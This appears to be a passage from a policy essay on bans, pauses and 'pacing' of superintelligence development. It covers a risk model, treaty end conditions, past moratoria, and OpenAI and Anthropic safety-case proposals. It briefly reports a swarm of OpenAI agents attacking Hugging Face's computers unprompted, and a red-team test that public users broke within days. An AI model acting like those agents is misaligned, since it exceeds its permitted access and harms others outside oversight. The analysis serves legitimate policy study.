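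Extreme pessimists get a different answer. When Yampolskiy guessed that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to 2%, Tamlyn Hunt replied in Scientific American that a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. If *a* is 1% and *c* is 2%, adding ten percentage points to *b* cuts the risk by only 0.1 points, because a temporary ban ends in disaster almost as often as no ban. The same increase in *b* would cut the risk by 9.9 points if the ban were permanent and never failed.

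In the model, a permanent ban has the same effect as setting *c* to 1, because a superintelligence that nobody builds can't go wrong. But a ban that must hold forever is less likely to succeed than one that must hold for 20 years. With the original numbers, a temporary ban with a 30% chance of success leaves a 68% risk, and a permanent ban needs a 15% chance of success to match that.

Those two bans would not be equally good, even with the same risk. The temporary ban leaves a 32% chance that people end up with an aligned superintelligence, while the permanent ban leaves a 17% chance of that and a 15% chance of having no superintelligence at all.

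The model leaves out the benefits lost by waiting. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If an aligned superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk in a world of 8 billion people is equivalent to 80 million deaths, so a delay of less than three years would cancel out a one-point cut in risk. But a ban that raised the chance of success from 20% to 60% would be worth decades of delay. The calculation overstates the loss from waiting, because without a ban the benefits would have only a 20% chance of arriving. It also leaves out people who aren't alive yet.

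The model also leaves out the possibility that a failed ban could be worse than no attempt. Research might move to countries that take less care, or the powers needed for enforcement might outlast the ban. Nor does the model count the harm people could do with an aligned superintelligence, such as using it to seize power.

### How would a ban end?

Finke looked at arms and environmental treaties, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that specified what would have to happen for the whole treaty to end because it had done its job. They mostly explain how a country can leave before then. An AI agreement would need something new, and Finke judges the possible conditions for relaxing its limits by four standards:

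| Condition | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Has precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparing for AI's risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed end date for the ban is simple, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A rule based on incidents would give anyone who wanted the ban to continue a reason to cause some. It would also measure the safety of existing AI, which is weak evidence of the safety of the AI that developers were waiting to build.

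Progress in preparation comes closest to the real question, but somebody has to measure it. Governments could ask a council of experts to forecast the chance of extinction, though they might disagree with its answer. They could instead have the council apply a technical test. One developer paid testers to attack a system, and in a combined 3,000 hours no tester broke it on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. Passing such a test would therefore mean little unless many people had tried hard to break the system for a long time.

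Finke suggests postponing the problem. The restrictions would start at once and last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the members couldn't settle on conditions by then, they could agree to extend the restrictions by two years or let the agreement end. A country could also leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken so far.

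A fixed-term ban gives governments a reason to join, since none of them has to accept a ban of unknown length. But the ban ends unless members agree to extend it, so a government that wanted to restart development could refuse both the conditions for restarting and the extension. A ban that continues until members agree to relax it would be safer if alignment turned out to be hard, but fewer governments would sign.

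Past moratoria have ended when scientists agreed on safety precautions or when a government set up a review system. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that moved genes between species. The following year they agreed on rules that required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, including the use of weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. Most of the work then resumed. In 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause three years later, when it had a system for reviewing such experiments.

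Other pauses were followed by lasting bans. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear plants for three months. Within a few months, parliament voted to close all the country's nuclear plants, and the last ones shut in 2023. In 1961 the Soviet Union broke a voluntary pause in nuclear testing, but a 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, with no end date. California made its five-year ban on reproductive cloning permanent.

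The biologists had a technical fix they trusted, and many of them wanted to get back to work. Germany's pause became permanent because no repair to the plants was likely to satisfy opponents of nuclear power. AI partly resembles both cases. Developers would press for an early end to a pause, but they might never be able to prove that superintelligence was safe if the law required it.

The Sanders–Casar bill sets an end condition for its pause on advanced AI, but its ban on superintelligence is permanent, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), also set an end condition. Introduced in March, it would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

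A permanent ban is easier to repeal than it sounds. A later Congress could vote to end this one, and Finke notes that under the general law of treaties, members can end any treaty if they all consent. In practice, permanence means that evidence of safety wouldn't automatically lead to a review, so supporters of the technology would have to persuade lawmakers to reopen the question.

### Slowing down instead

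In September 2026 Amodei proposed "pacing", a course between a ban and business as usual. Companies would keep training new models but take enough time to align them, and outsiders would check that they had. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

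His plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and limits, and finally governments would try to include countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

OpenAI's version emphasises the burden of proof more. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score, before continuing it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it can't yet make them as rigorous as those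 for an aircraft.

OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training include some internal checks, according to the journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (in Chinese). A member of a different team writes a report looking for holes in the safety case. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review it, and any of them can veto the training run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a serious alert.

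OpenAI had done something similar the month before. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" from smaller ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now thinks it should train frontier models without live internet access.

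Pacing would work mainly by raising *a*, the chance that alignment succeeds without a ban. In the model, raising *a* from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the risk by seven percentage points, as much as raising *b* by 17.5 percentage points. If the extra time raises *a* that much, pacing could be a better use of political effort than a ban that probably won't pass.

But a company that writes its own safety case and appoints the people who can veto a run is in a similar position to the manufacturer that estimated the failure rate of its own M85 bomblets. Outside evaluators are supposed to prevent this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

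The companies also say clearly that they don't intend to stop. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman wrote that "when we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'". In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely, though he promised to stop if he came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes this, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

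President Trump has rejected calls to slow down. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* quotes him saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Without a law, a company that takes more care risks falling behind one that doesn't.

OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to the supporters of a ban. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, it proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. The company argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, and says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of the future. On this view, aligning the most powerful systems would not be enough to justify building them.

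OpenAI wants to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so lower scores are better. Perplexity measures what a model can do more directly than FLOP does, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would also use other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor its models reliably.

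Pacing could make a ban less likely if it convinced politicians that the companies had the problem under control. But it could also make a ban easier to introduce, because both would need outside inspectors, common measures of progress and a rule for deciding when to stop. Scher and colleagues include a plan for reaching their full agreement in stages, so even strong supporters of a halt don't expect it to happen all at once.

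### Does it help to call alignment hopeless?

There seems to be no direct evidence on this. A good test would be to tell some people that alignment is impossible and others that it isn't ready yet, then compare their support for a ban and their willingness to act.

Telling governments that nobody can align superintelligence could, in theory, lead them either to act or to ignore the problem. Wildavsky thought that policymakers ignore problems without solutions. A call for prohibition gives them something to do, unless they are also told that somebody will build superintelligence anyway.

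Indirect evidence suggests that politicians don't need to hear that alignment is impossible before they support a ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He argued that the companies' own leaders acknowledged they were losing control of the technology, which is a claim about what is happening now. He announced the bill on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and less than two months after the Hugging Face attack, so he seems more likely to have been reacting to events than to theory.

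The bill's supporters disagree about how bad the prospects are. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the present course. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". He evidently sees no conflict between doing safety work and supporting a ban.

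A campaign based on the claim that alignment is hopeless would also be easier to undermine. Every model that behaved better than the last would look like evidence against that claim, even if the improvement had no bearing on superintelligence. Campaigners against autonomous weapons face the same risk as target recognition improves. The claim that alignment isn't ready is easier to defend and is enough to support a moratorium.

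People can also be too fatalistic about bans. Amodei once wrote that even slowing AI substantially was untenable, and he now argues for slowing it.
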